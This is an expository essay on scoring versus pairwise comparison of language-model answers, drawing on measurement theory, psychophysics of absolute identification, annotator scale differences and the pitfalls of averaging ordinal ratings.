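# Scoring and Comparing Answers to Complex Instructions: Why Scores Are Hard to Give and Why Choices Do Not Show the Size of a Gap

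## Scoring one answer and choosing between two

A language model, a program that writes text in reply to an instruction, can produce many answers to the same instruction. Its developers need people, called annotators, to tell them which answers are good. Annotators mostly work in one of two ways. In a rating, the annotator scores one answer by itself, for example from 1 to 7. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator reads two answers to the same instruction and picks the better one.

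Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) describe a familiar drawback of each method in *Peering Through Preferences*. They write that ratings "are hard to determine for complex instructions", such as a request for a poem on roses and a lake in Shakespearean style. Comparisons, which they call "rankings", are easy to collect even for an instruction like that, but a comparison "does not quantify the gap between the pair of responses".

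The claim appears in the introduction, as background to an experiment on whether scores and choices about the same answers agree. The paper tests neither half of it. It cites four references in support, but later uses three of them only as examples of work that used ratings or comparisons. So the claim is closer to common knowledge among people who collect such data than to a finding. It may well be right, but the evidence for it has to come from other work.

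### Three poems

Suppose a model has answered the instruction about roses and a lake three times. The poems, invented here, begin like this:

- Poem A, a sonnet: "The rose that leans to drink her own red face / From waters stiller than a lover's vow"
- Poem B, also a sonnet: "O roses fair, thou bloomest by the lake, / And I doth weep for gentle beauty's sake"
- Poem C, four lines long: "Roses are red, the lake is blue, / I wrote this poem just for you"

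| | Rating | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator sees | the instruction and one poem | the instruction and two poems |
| The question | How good is this answer, from 1 to 7? | Which answer is better? |
| The record for these poems | A: 6, B: 4, C: 2 | A beats B, A beats C, B beats C |

In the guidelines that Bansal and colleagues wrote, a 1 means that the answer is useless or could do real damage, and a 7 means that the annotator can't think of any way to improve it. The guidelines don't define the scores in between. They ask the annotator to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with his or her own judgment. An annotator who sees only poem B therefore has to decide how many points to deduct for "I doth", and whether a clumsy sonnet that did what the instruction asked should get a 3 or a 5. If the same annotator sees A and B together, he or she can tell that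 A is better without deciding either question.

The last row of the table shows the drawback. A recorded winner is a pairwise comparison stored only as the name of the better answer, so "A beats B" has the same form as "A beats C". Anyone who reads the poems can see that C is much further than B from what the instruction asked for, but the record doesn't show this. Bansal and colleagues also let annotators answer "equal", which separates ties from wins but doesn't distinguish narrow wins from large ones.

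### Order and size

Researchers usually analyse judgments like these by assuming that every answer has a quality, a number that nobody can observe directly, and treating the judgments as evidence about it. The gap between two answers is the difference between their qualities. Ordinal information covers only the order of the answers, such as that A is better than B and B is better than C. Cardinal information also covers the relative sizes of the gaps, for instance that the gap between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B.

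The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, tied this distinction to how much one can change the numbers on a scale without losing the information they carry. An ordinal scale allows any transformation that keeps the order. What Stevens called an interval scale, which carries cardinal information in the sense used here, allows only transformations of the form *x′ = ax + b*, with *a* positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These change the unit and the zero point but preserve the ratios between differences.

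Say the three poems have qualities 1, 4 and 6.

| | C | B | A | Gap from C to B | Gap from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| *10x + 5* | 15 | 45 | 65 | 30 | 20 |
| *x²* | 1 | 16 | 36 | 15 | 20 |

Multiplying the scores by ten and adding five changes every number but keeps the ratio of the two gaps at 3 to 2. Squaring the scores keeps the poems in the same order, but the step from B to A, which was the smaller gap, becomes the larger one. All three rows agree with the recorded winners, so a developer can't use those three records to determine whether it is more valuable to turn doggerel into a clumsy sonnet or a clumsy sonnet into a good one.

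Even cardinal information in this sense does not let us say that A is six times as good as C. That would require a true zero, meaning a poem with no quality at all, and the second row of the table shows how easily the zero can be shifted.

Ratings may be ordinal, as comparisons are, rather than cardinal, even though the numbers from 1 to 7 look evenly spaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Measurement in Science* notes that when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think that the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Bansal and colleagues describe a rating as "an ordinal value", but they average the scores of three annotators and train a model to predict the score as a number, and both operations treat the steps as equal.

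Stevens wrote that most of the scales psychologists use are ordinal, and that an average computed on such a scale is wrong to the extent that its steps are unequal. He still saw no good purpose in banning such averages, because they so often gave fruitful results. Comparisons leave out the size of the gap between two answers, but ratings show it only to the extent that annotators keep their steps even.

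### What the judgments are for

Developers use such judgments to rank models. For *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for models that generate video, seven annotators cast 2,696 pairwise votes, which were enough to put six models in order. Developers also use the judgments in training, where a person cannot judge every answer that a language model writes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure in three steps. Developers collect human feedback, train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score that fits the feedback, and then adjust the language model until its own answers score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places this procedure between two other stages of current training, one that teaches a model to follow instructions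 from examples and one that rewards it on tasks with checkable results. It associates the procedure with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify. Preferences about a Shakespearean poem are of this kind, yet the reward model has to give the poem a score even when the annotators only picked winners. Developers usually derive scores from such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that links the size of the gap between two scores to the probability that one answer beats the other.

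### Why Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons

Training from choices predates today's chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to 2011, when Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours instead of numerical rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular. In that study, contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They chose the better clip, taking three to five seconds for an average pair.

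Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they had found it "much easier for humans to provide consistent comparisons" than consistent scores, especially for the simulated robots and for goals such as a backflip, which had no ready-made reward. They give no figures for this observation. They did compare the two kinds of feedback in an experiment, but the feedback came from a program that knew the true reward of every clip. The program supplied either the winner of each pair or the clip's total reward. On the robot tasks, training on winners worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that a network had trouble fitting them. On the Atari games, where the researchers had cut each reward down to little more than its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. The experiment tests what a neural network can learn from flawless feedback,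 not whether a person would give the same clip the same score twice.

Christiano and colleagues stored each judgment as the two clips and a pair of weights, with all the weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the contractor called them equally good. They left out pairs that the contractor could not compare. The format could record a 70 to 30 split from someone who leaned towards one clip without being sure, but nobody asked the contractors for one. The judgments didn't determine the overall level of the rewards either. In the researchers' formula, adding the same constant to every predicted reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, so they set the average to zero by convention.

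### Effort, consistency and information

"Hard" and "easy" can describe the effort a judgment takes or the consistency of the results, while a method's ability to "quantify" a gap depends on the information it provides. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) measured effort and consistency, and analysed information. They set up seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people for each task. They randomly assigned each person either to give numbers or to choose the larger of two.

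Choosing took less time in all seven tasks. People took a median of 70 seconds to estimate the ages of ten strangers from photographs, and 31 seconds when they only had to say who was older. For judging advertising taglines, the times were 342 and 251 seconds. But these times are for the whole task, and the comparison version presented its items in pairs. If each photograph appeared in just one pair, people made ten estimates in 70 seconds and five choices in 31, so each judgment took nearly the same time, about seven seconds for an estimate and six for a choice. The number of judgments also affects the cost. Bansal and colleagues collected five answers to each instruction, which make ten pairs. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. The comparisons cost more partly because they submitted each pair in both orders.

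To compare scores with direct choices, Shah and colleagues converted the scores into choices by checking which of two items had received the higher number. For distances between cities, 46% of the choices derived from scores were wrong, against 17% of the direct ones. The taglines have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how often people disagreed with each other, which was 31% for choices derived from scores and 29% for direct choices. This was the smallest difference in any of the seven tasks, and the tagline task is the one most like judging a poem.

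More recent evidence is more favorable to comparisons, though it also comes from outside language. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, the correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairwise comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranges overlap considerably. The scores differed much more than the rankings. One annotator's average was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the ends of the scale, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators. Annotators can roughly agree about order while using the numbers quite differently. Comparisons do not remove such habits entirely, since some annotators never declared a tie and one did so in about a quarter of cases.

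A score can convey more information than a choice. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, while a score from 1 to 7 can convey up to log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, and a score from 0 to 100 up to about 6.7 bits. But Shah and colleagues found that sorting people's scores gave a less accurate order than asking people for the order directly. They therefore reject the argument that scores can never be worse than choices, given that they can be sorted into an order. People apparently do not compare two things by scoring each in their heads and subtracting, so a direct choice is a separate measurement with its own errors, and is sometimes more accurate.

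Which method gives better estimates depends on how noisy each one is. In the models that Shah and colleagues analysed, the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of judgments under either method, so collecting more of both does not by itself change which is more accurate. They advise trying both on a few items whose true values are known and preferring comparisons if their noise is low enough, but such items are hard to find for sonnets.

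The distinction also clarifies the objection Whitfill and Slocum (2025) raise in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. They write that earlier researchers avoided cardinal feedback for fear of noise, poor calibration and mental load on annotators, which are worries about consistency and effort. Their own objection is that choices leave out information. If one answer corrects a dangerous medical error and another only has nicer wording, a record of winners counts each improvement as one win, even if an annotator makes both choices quickly and consistently.

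## Why people place single items on a scale poorly

An annotator who rates one poem has to place it on a scale with no other poem in view. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since 1900, mostly with items much simpler than poems. In an absolute identification task, the experimenter chooses a set of items that differ in only one respect, such as ten tones of different pitch, and numbers them from lowest to highest. The listener hears one tone at a time, in random order, and answers with its number. The experimenter usually gives the correct number before playing the next tone.

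People are bad at placing single items on a scale. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes an experiment by Pollack in which listeners identified tones from sets of 2 to 14, spread evenly over more than six octaves, from 100 to 8,000 Hz. Listeners never confused the tones in sets of two or three and rarely did in sets of four, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more.

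Pollack's listeners could hear well enough to tell the tones apart. Laming (2025), in *Relativity in Human Judgment*, estimates that the same range contains about 2,000 just noticeable differences, each a difference in pitch that people judge correctly 75% of the time when they hear two tones in close succession. Neighbouring tones in a set of 14 are nearly half an octave apart, or about 150 just noticeable differences on average, so most people could easily tell them apart if they heard one right after the other. But Pollack's listeners heard them about 25 seconds apart and often gave one tone the other's number.

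### From bits to categories

The percentage of correct answers is a poor way to compare a set of 4 tones with a set of 14, since a guess is more likely to be right in the smaller set. Researchers therefore measure how much information the answers transmit. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities, and every doubling of the possibilities adds another bit, so that singling out one of eight takes three. The information that an answer transmits about an item is, on average,

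*I = Σ p(s, r) log₂ [ p(s, r) / (p(s) p(r)) ]*

Here *p(s, r)* is the proportion of trials on which item *s* appeared and got the answer *r*, while *p(s)* and *p(r)* are the overall proportions of that item and that answer. The sum runs over all combinations of item and answer. With four equally frequent tones, perfect answers transmit 2 bits and blind guesses transmit none. A listener who always knows whether a tone belongs to the lower or the upper pair, but guesses within the pair, transmits 1 bit.

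As Pollack added tones, the transmitted information rose and then levelled off at about 2.3 bits. A listener who never made a mistake would transmit the same amount with about five tones, since 2^2.3 is about 4.9. (Miller put the limit at 2.5 bits, or about six tones, for the same data.) Actual listeners given 14 tones make errors all along the scale, mostly by a step or two, rather than sorting the tones into five groups.

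Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, collected such limits for many attributes, ranging from 1.5 bits for the intensity of an odour to 4.5 bits for the angle of a line. The last column below converts some of them in the same way.

| Attribute | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of an odour | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
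| Pitch | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3.0 to 4.9 |
| Loudness | 1.9 to 2.2 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5.3 to 8.0 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 8.6 to 11.3 |
| Position between two marks | 3.2 to 3.9 | 9.2 to 14.9 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7.0 to 22.6 |

Laming treats five categories as the practical limit and attributes larger numbers to available reference points. The study that found 4.5 bits for angles took place in a darkened cinema, where people could arguably still compare each line with the vertical and the horizontal. This explanation is plausible for angles and for a pointer between two marks. But line lengths and areas also exceed five categories in Laming's table, and he names no reference point for them. It may be safer to say that the limit is low for nearly everything and that five is typical of sounds. Miller's average for the attributes known in 1956 was 2.6 bits,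 or about six and a half categories. He also mentioned that people with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 pitches, which he said he could not explain.

A limit of 2.3 or 2.6 bits is only a little below the 2.8 that a rating from 1 to 7 can convey. Miller remarked that psychologists had long used seven points because finer categories seemed to add little, and that the results for pitch supported this choice. A scale from 0 to 100 can convey far more than either limit. Hake and Garner asked people to report the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others only with the positions the experimenters used. The limit was about 3.25 bits either way.

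### Spacing, position and order

Spacing items further apart helps people identify them, but only while neighbouring items are hard to tell apart. In an experiment described by Laming, Braida and Durlach used ten loudnesses and varied the step between them from 0.25 to 6 decibels. Transmitted information rose over the smallest spacings and then stopped rising. Stewart and colleagues found much the same for pitch. When each of ten tones was 6% higher in frequency than the one below, listeners transmitted 1.26 bits. At 12% they transmitted 1.41 bits, and in a later experiment with different people and a spacing of 25%, the figure was again 1.41. According to Miller, someone who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another will also make mistakes when all ten come in a single series.

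People label the items at the ends of a set more accurately than those in the middle, partly because an item at the end has neighbours on only one side, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong. Accuracy also depends on the size of the set. Lacouture and Marley found that people could identify two neighbouring items almost perfectly when there were no others, but did considerably worse on the same two items in the middle of a larger set. Stewart and colleagues observed the advantage at the ends even in people who used the extreme labels less often than the central ones, so a preference for the extreme labels doesn't fully explain it.

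Answers also depend on the order of the items. People pull each answer toward the previous item, which is called assimilation. In Ward and Lockhead's experiment on loudness, listeners underestimated a tone that came after a softer one and overestimated a tone that came after a louder one, and the error grew with the difference between the two. Earlier items have a weaker, opposite effect, called contrast, which fades after about five trials. In their first experiment, Stewart and colleagues analysed data from 119 people, 100 of whom showed all three of assimilation, contrast and the advantage at the ends. People who had to identify ten tones got each tone right more than 98% of the time when it came twice in a row, but had trouble when the tone changed.

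### The relative judgment model

Most models of absolute identification assume that people compare each item with something in long-term memory, such as the other items in the set, the two ends of the range or the boundaries between labels. Stewart and colleagues proposed instead that people compare each item with the one just before it, whose correct label they have just been told, and add the difference to that label. If the last tone was number 4 and this one sounds three steps higher, they answer 7.

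The next example adds errors to the model. Suppose a listener in a ten-tone experiment hears tone 9 and then tone 4, learns that the second tone was number 4, and then hears tone 8. The example uses the values that best fit the researchers' first experiment.

1. The listener perceives the difference between the current tone and the last, which is 8 − 4 = 4 steps. (In the model, the perceived difference is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two frequencies. For tones a fixed percentage apart, this amounts to counting steps.)
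2. The listener partly confuses this difference with earlier ones. The change from tone 9 to tone 4 was −5 steps, and 0.112 of it leaks into the current difference, leaving 4 − 0.56 = 3.44 steps.
3. The listener converts steps into labels. The learned unit is slightly too small, at 0.961 of a step per label, so the difference becomes 3.44 / 0.961 = 3.58 labels. Added to the previous label, this gives 4 + 3.58 = 7.58.
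4. Noise enters as the listener turns this estimate into an answer. The noise grows with the number of labels still possible. Since the tone was clearly higher than number 4, six labels remain, from 5 to 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 6 × 0.216 = 1.30 labels.
5. The listener gives the label whose interval contains the noisy estimate. The model places the boundaries a little further out from the middle of the scale than the halfway points, so the interval for 8 runs from 7.75 to 8.87.

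With these values, the listener has a 29% chance of correctly answering 8 and a 32% chance of answering 7. In symbols, the estimate is

*R = F + D/λ + ρσZ*

where *F* is the previous correct label, *D* the difference after the leak, *λ* the learned unit, *ρ* the number of labels still possible, *σ* the basic level of noise and *Z* a random draw from a standard normal distribution.

Assimilation and contrast both follow from the second step. If the learned unit is exact, the estimate works out as

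*R = Sₙ + α₁Sₙ₋₁ − (α₁ − α₂)Sₙ₋₂ − … + noise*

Here *Sₙ* is the current item, and *α₁*, *α₂* and so on are the shares of earlier differences that leak in. The previous item has a positive weight. The items before it have negative weights if recent differences leak in more than old ones. With the fitted values of 0.112 and 0.101, the previous item has a weight of +0.112 and the item before it has a weight of −0.011.

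The model also accounts for the other regularities. Wider spacing increases the differences and the learned unit by the same factor, so neither the number of labels in the third step nor the noise in the fourth changes. Items at the ends are easier to identify because they leave fewer labels open on average. Averaged over every possible previous tone, 4.6 labels remain when the listener hears tone 1, and 6.6 remain when the listener hears tone 5.

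### The dispute over the mechanism

Stewart and colleagues tested the model by giving people false feedback on 5% of trials, stating that the correct label was one higher or lower than it really was. If people add a difference to the last label, their next answer should be off by one label in the same direction. The 19 participants' answers did shift that way, but by only 0.57 of a label on average. The researchers suggest that people also made some use of the tone before the last. A rival model called SAMBA, in which people judge items against remembered ends of the range, can produce the same effect if feedback helps people remember those ends, so the experiment does not decide between the two models.

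In 2007, Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected to the model's predictions about large jumps. If tone 10 follows tone 1, nine labels are still possible, so the model adds a lot of noise and predicts that people will do badly. In an experiment on line lengths, however, people did better after the largest jumps than after medium-sized ones. Brown and colleagues could adjust the model to fit this pattern, but then it failed elsewhere.

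Stewart (2007), in *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, replied by examining three more data sets and found the same pattern in all of them. When he fitted the original model to each person's individual trials instead of to averages, it did predict better performance after the largest jumps, but it underestimated the improvement. He then revised the model so that people could compare an item with the one two trials back whenever that one was much closer. This helped, but the revised model still fell short for the two data sets that used visual lengths. Stewart acknowledges that if people could compare an item with any earlier one, the model would effectively become one of long-term memory, and he describes the two kinds of model as opposite ends of a continuum.

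Another objection was that a single unit of difference per label can't work when the items are unevenly spaced. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, answered that a listener can learn the spacing from differences alone. A listener who hears that tone 2 is much louder than tone 1, and that tone 3 is only slightly louder than tone 2, knows a good deal about the set without remembering how loud any tone was. Critics count this knowledge as long-term memory of the set, so the disagreement is partly about what to call "relative".

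In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016) asked whether people can judge differences well enough for the model to work. They used eight lines, each 16% longer than the last. In one experiment, 22 students identified the lines one at a time and also did a matching task, in which they saw all eight lines in a ring around a ninth and had to find the one of the same length. In both tasks, the students were faster and more accurate for the shortest and longest lines. The researchers take this as a sign that people identify a line by comparing it with remembered examples of the whole set, much as they compare it with visible ones in the matching task. However, the patterns for the two tasks differed significantly in shape, and two tasks can produce similar errors for different reasons.

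In the other experiment, 16 students saw one line at a time and reported how many sizes, from 0 to 7, separated it from the previous one. When the same line came twice in a row, only 35% of their answers were correct, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing, and for the larger differences they did no better than chance. Guest and colleagues added each reported difference to the previous line's number to get a label for each line. These labels were far less accurate than the ones people gave in ordinary identification, and they were no more accurate for lines at the ends of the range.

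This counts against the relative judgment model, though perhaps less than it first appears to. Guest and colleagues point out that people might use a difference without being able to report it, and that their feedback gave the size of the jump but not the position of the line in the set. They also tested only lines. The model had already done worst on visual lengths in Stewart's analysis, and he suspected that people in those experiments were comparing the lengths with other things in view, such as the edge of the screen. A similar test with tones would help show whether people are equally bad at reporting differences between them.

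People also seem to keep some memory of absolute levels. When Ward and Lockhead changed the loudness of a whole set of tones from one day to the next, people's answers still leaned toward the previous day's labels. Stewart and colleagues accept this, but doubt that this memory is precise enough to identify tones. The SAMBA model needed a relative component to explain why people do so well on repeated items. In one fit, it used the previous item as a reference on 62.5% of trials.

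Both camps agree that people can identify only a few items on most scales, and that their label for an item depends on the rest of the set and on what came just before. Both also assume that people choose a label by comparing the item with something else, whether the last item, the ends of the range or remembered examples. Rating a single item therefore also involves a comparison, but the person has to supply the reference from memory.

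### From tones to texts

Laming opens his book with a schoolteacher marking a bundle of exam scripts. Nobody knows the true marks, so one cannot work out from the given marks alone how each depends on the script before it. Tones avoid this problem because their true values are known, but Laming warns that results for tones need not hold for scripts, and they need not hold for poems either. The limit appears even with the simplest items, so it doesn't show whether complex instructions make rating harder.

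Unlike tones that differ only in pitch, poems vary in many ways at once. Miller suggested that this kind of variation is why we can recognise hundreds of faces but only a handful of pitches. Listeners who identified both the pitch and the loudness of tones transmitted 3.1 bits, which is more than for pitch alone (2.5 bits) or loudness alone (2.3 bits), but well short of the sum. However, those listeners reported each attribute separately, whereas an annotator has to combine everything into one number. Having more attributes makes a poem easier to identify, but it is much less clear that it helps an annotator choose between a 4 and a 5.

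The variety among texts probably helps annotators remember them. People lose track of a pitch quickly, especially if they hear similar tones in between, but an annotator may well remember a line like "O roses fair, thou bloomest by the lake" for the rest of the afternoon. Annotators can also reread an answer, which a listener can't do with a tone. If the limit for tones comes from people's poor memory of earlier ones, people may do better with texts.

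Annotators may also have better reference points. Bansal and colleagues' guidelines describe the scores 1 and 7 in words, and in the laboratory the highest limits come from tasks with something fixed to compare against, such as two marks on a dial. But an answer that one can't think of any way to improve is a much vaguer reference than a mark on a dial. Examples may also help less than one would like. Pollack tried playing a tone and announcing its number just before the tone to be identified. According to Laming, this greatly improved accuracy when the two tones were the same, but the improvement did not extend to neighbouring tones.

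Annotators are also worse off than participants in these experiments because they usually get no feedback. Participants usually learn the correct label after every trial, but there is often no correct score to tell an annotator. Stewart and colleagues assume that people without feedback treat their own last answer as if it had been right, so a mistake affects the next answer too. In their simulation of ten tones, removing feedback reduced the information transmitted about the current tone from 1.23 to 0.73 bits and raised the separate influence of the previous answer from 0.05 to 0.82 bits. These are predictions of a disputed model, and the exact numbers may well be wrong, but experiments have also found that the previous answer matters more without feedback. Laming reports, from an experiment with 36,000 judgments of loudness, that feedback weakens the link between successive answers.

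Listeners also know how many tones there are and what makes one higher than another. In Stewart and colleagues' first experiment, they mistook the direction of a change in only 1.2% of their answers. Annotators don't know in advance how good or bad the answers will get, and they have to decide what counts as better before they can decide by how much. They also often move from one kind of task to another, say from a poem to a question about tax. Stewart and Chater tested a similar switch with eight levels of loudness, playing each sound at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. People identified the loudness less accurately when the type of sound had just changed, even though the previous sound biased their answers less. This suggests that the previous item is useful as a reference as well as a source of error, and that an annotator who keeps changing tasks may lose some of its benefit.

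*Psychophysics and the judgment of price* (Matthews and Stewart, 2009) provides the most direct evidence that order effects extend beyond tones. People judged the prices of a series of items, and each judgment was biased toward their previous answer. Price, like quality, has to be worked out from many features of an object. If ratings of poems behave in the same way, an annotator who would otherwise give the clumsy sonnet a 4 might give it a little less after scoring the doggerel a 2, and a little more after scoring the good sonnet a 6. This is the reverse of what one might expect, which is that the clumsy sonnet would look better after the doggerel. Showing the poems to each annotator in a different random order would keep the bias from always favouring the same poem, but the individual scores would still be less consistent.

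## Why complex instructions make scoring harder, and whether rubrics help

An answer to a complex instruction can meet one requirement and miss another. The request for a Shakespearean poem on roses and a lake has requirements for both form and content. An annotator who gives the poem a single score must judge how well it meets each requirement and decide how much each one counts, which the instruction doesn't specify.

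Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, always agree on how well a poem meets each demand. They read the good sonnet (poem A) and the clumsy one (poem B) from the earlier example, and a new poem D in free verse: "The lake has kept the colour of the roses / and given back the thorns." Ana counts form as 70% of the total and content as 30%, while Ben counts form as 30% and content as 70%.

| Poem | Form | Content | Ana's total | Ben's total |
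|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good sonnet | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B, clumsy sonnet | 6 | 2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| D, free verse | 2 | 6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

On a scale of whole numbers, Ana gives poem B a 5 and Ben gives it a 3. They disagree only about the weights, but a developer who sees just these scores might think one of them misread the poem.

Asking for a choice doesn't always help, since Ana prefers B to D and Ben prefers D to B. It does help when one poem is at least as good as the other in every respect. Both annotators prefer A to B, and would with any other weights, but A's lead is 1.2 points for Ana and 2.8 for Ben. Such clear pairs probably become rarer as instructions add requirements, so complexity is likely to make choices harder too.

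Ana and Ben could agree on the same weights and still give different scores. Bansal and colleagues' guidelines describe only a 1 and a 7, so one annotator may think a 5 means a decent poem with a few flaws, while another may think it means a very good one.

### Offset and stretch

A simple model describes such differences between annotators:

*score = offset + stretch × quality + noise*

The offset is how generous or severe an annotator is across all answers. The stretch is how widely the annotator spreads scores for the same differences in quality. The noise is the part of the score that would change if the annotator scored the same answer again. In the next table, poems A, B and C have qualities 6, 4 and 2, and there is no noise.

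| Annotator | Offset | Stretch | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Dan | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Eve | −1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

All three judge the poems the same way, but poem B gets a 4, a 5 and a 3. This is a false disagreement, unlike the one between Ana and Ben, who rank B and D differently. Differences in how annotators use the scale can also produce a false order. If Dan scores only the doggerel and Eve scores only the clumsy sonnet, the doggerel scores higher, 4 to 3. In a pairwise comparison, the offset cancels because the same annotator applies it to both poems, and a positive stretch can't change which poem is ahead.

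Real scores often look like this. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), British participants rated texts on five-point scales. Their agreement was modest, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of consistency that is 1 when scores match perfectly) of at most 0.55. But two participants seldom took opposite sides on whether a text seemed authentic, and they mostly differed by one point on relevance, coherence and content. Either different offsets or ordinary noise would produce this pattern.

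A common correction is to subtract each annotator's average and divide by the spread of their scores. This works perfectly for Cara, Dan and Eve, who all end up with 1.22, 0 and −1.22. It works less well if they score different poems, since Eve may look severe only because she got bad ones. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) discusses this problem for conferences, where each reviewer scores only a few papers. It quotes John Langford, a chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". People's scales may also differ in ways that shifting and stretching can't correct. In one of Wang and Shah's examples, on a scale from 0 to 1, a moderate reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 mean the same as an extreme reviewer's 0.1 and 0.9.

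Wang and Shah prove that scores can hold useful information beyond the order in which each person ranks the answers, although many researchers have concluded that only the order is worth keeping. Suppose Dan would give poem B 5 points and poem C 4, while Eve would give B 3 and C 1. A developer randomly gives one poem to Dan and the other to Eve. If Dan gets C, then C wins by 4 to 3. If Dan gets B, then B wins by 5 to 1. Trusting the higher score is therefore right half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin. But the misleading lead is smaller than the correct one. B's two possible leads, −1 and 4, add up to 3, which is Dan's own lead for B over C (1 point) plus Eve's (2 points). This sum must be positive if each of them would score the better poem higher, so a misleading lead is always smaller than the correct one.

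A rule that trusts large leads more than small ones therefore does better than a coin flip, whatever scales the annotators use. One such rule picks the poem with the higher score with probability ½(1 + *d*/(1 + *d*)), where *d* is the lead. It picks B 25% of the time in the first case and 90% in the second, or 57.5% on average. The gain is small. Wang and Shah have careful work such as peer review in mind, and they note that in quick online tasks people's scores may contradict their own rankings.

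No correction can restore a difference that the scale has cut off. An annotator with an offset of 3 and a stretch of 1 would want to give poem A a 9 and poem B a 7, but would have to give both a 7. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) reports that users of automatic dialogue systems rated 3,608 of their own conversations from 1 to 5 and gave 44% of them a 5. Two of these conversations picked at random have a 19% chance of both having the top score. Scores can also bunch in the middle. An annotator with an offset of 3.2 and a stretch of 0.2 would give poems A, B and C 4.4, 4.0 and 3.6, which all round to 4.

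The offset may also drift during a session, for instance as an annotator gets tired or learns how good the answers generally are. If an annotator becomes a point more severe over an afternoon and scores all of one model's answers first, that model gets an unfair advantage. Randomizing the order helps here too, but only on average. In a comparison, the drift affects both answers about equally.

### When relabelling reverses an average

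The offset and stretch model assumes that the steps on the scale are equal. If they aren't, an average can put two systems in the wrong order even when one perfectly consistent annotator gives all the scores. Suppose system X always writes clumsy sonnets, which get a 4. System Y writes good sonnets half the time, which get a 6, and doggerel the other half, which gets a 1. The second row of the table keeps the order of the labels but makes the step from 5 to 6 four times as large as the others.

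| Labels for the seven categories | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 4 | (1 + 6) / 2 = 3.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4 | (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 |

The poems are the same under both sets of labels. If the scores carry only ordinal information, both sets are equally good, and we can't tell from the data which system has the higher average. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) states more generally that a ranking of ordinal averages is meaningful only if it holds under every relabelling that keeps the order.

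One can check this condition by splitting the difference between the averages into steps:

*X's average − Y's average = Σ (size of step) × (X's share above the step − Y's share above it)*

All of X's poems get past each of the three steps up to 4, compared with half of Y's. Half of Y's poems also get past each of the next two steps, but none of X's do. X is therefore ahead on three steps and Y on two, so Y wins if its two steps are large enough. If X had been ahead or level on every step, no relabelling could have reversed the result.

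Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, criticize the usual way of ranking systems that write text, which is to average annotators' scores. Like Stevens, they point out that averaging treats the steps of the scale as equal. They cite a survey in which 31 of 38 papers used such averages, only one with a stated reason.

They also show that equal steps between scores aren't enough to rank systems correctly. Suppose an annotator judges quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. A system whose texts are all worth 3.0 gets an average of 3. A system whose texts are worth 2.1 half the time and 3.1 the other half gets an average of 3.5, because its texts are rounded up to 3 and 4, although its true average is 2.6. Rounding can reverse the order only when the true averages are less than one step apart, but new systems are often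 only slightly better than old ones.

According to Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, averaging scores across people also requires annotators to agree on the best and worst possible answers and give them the same values. Translators can come close to this if they see a correct and an incorrect translation as references. But nobody can supply the best possible story or, presumably, the best possible poem about roses.

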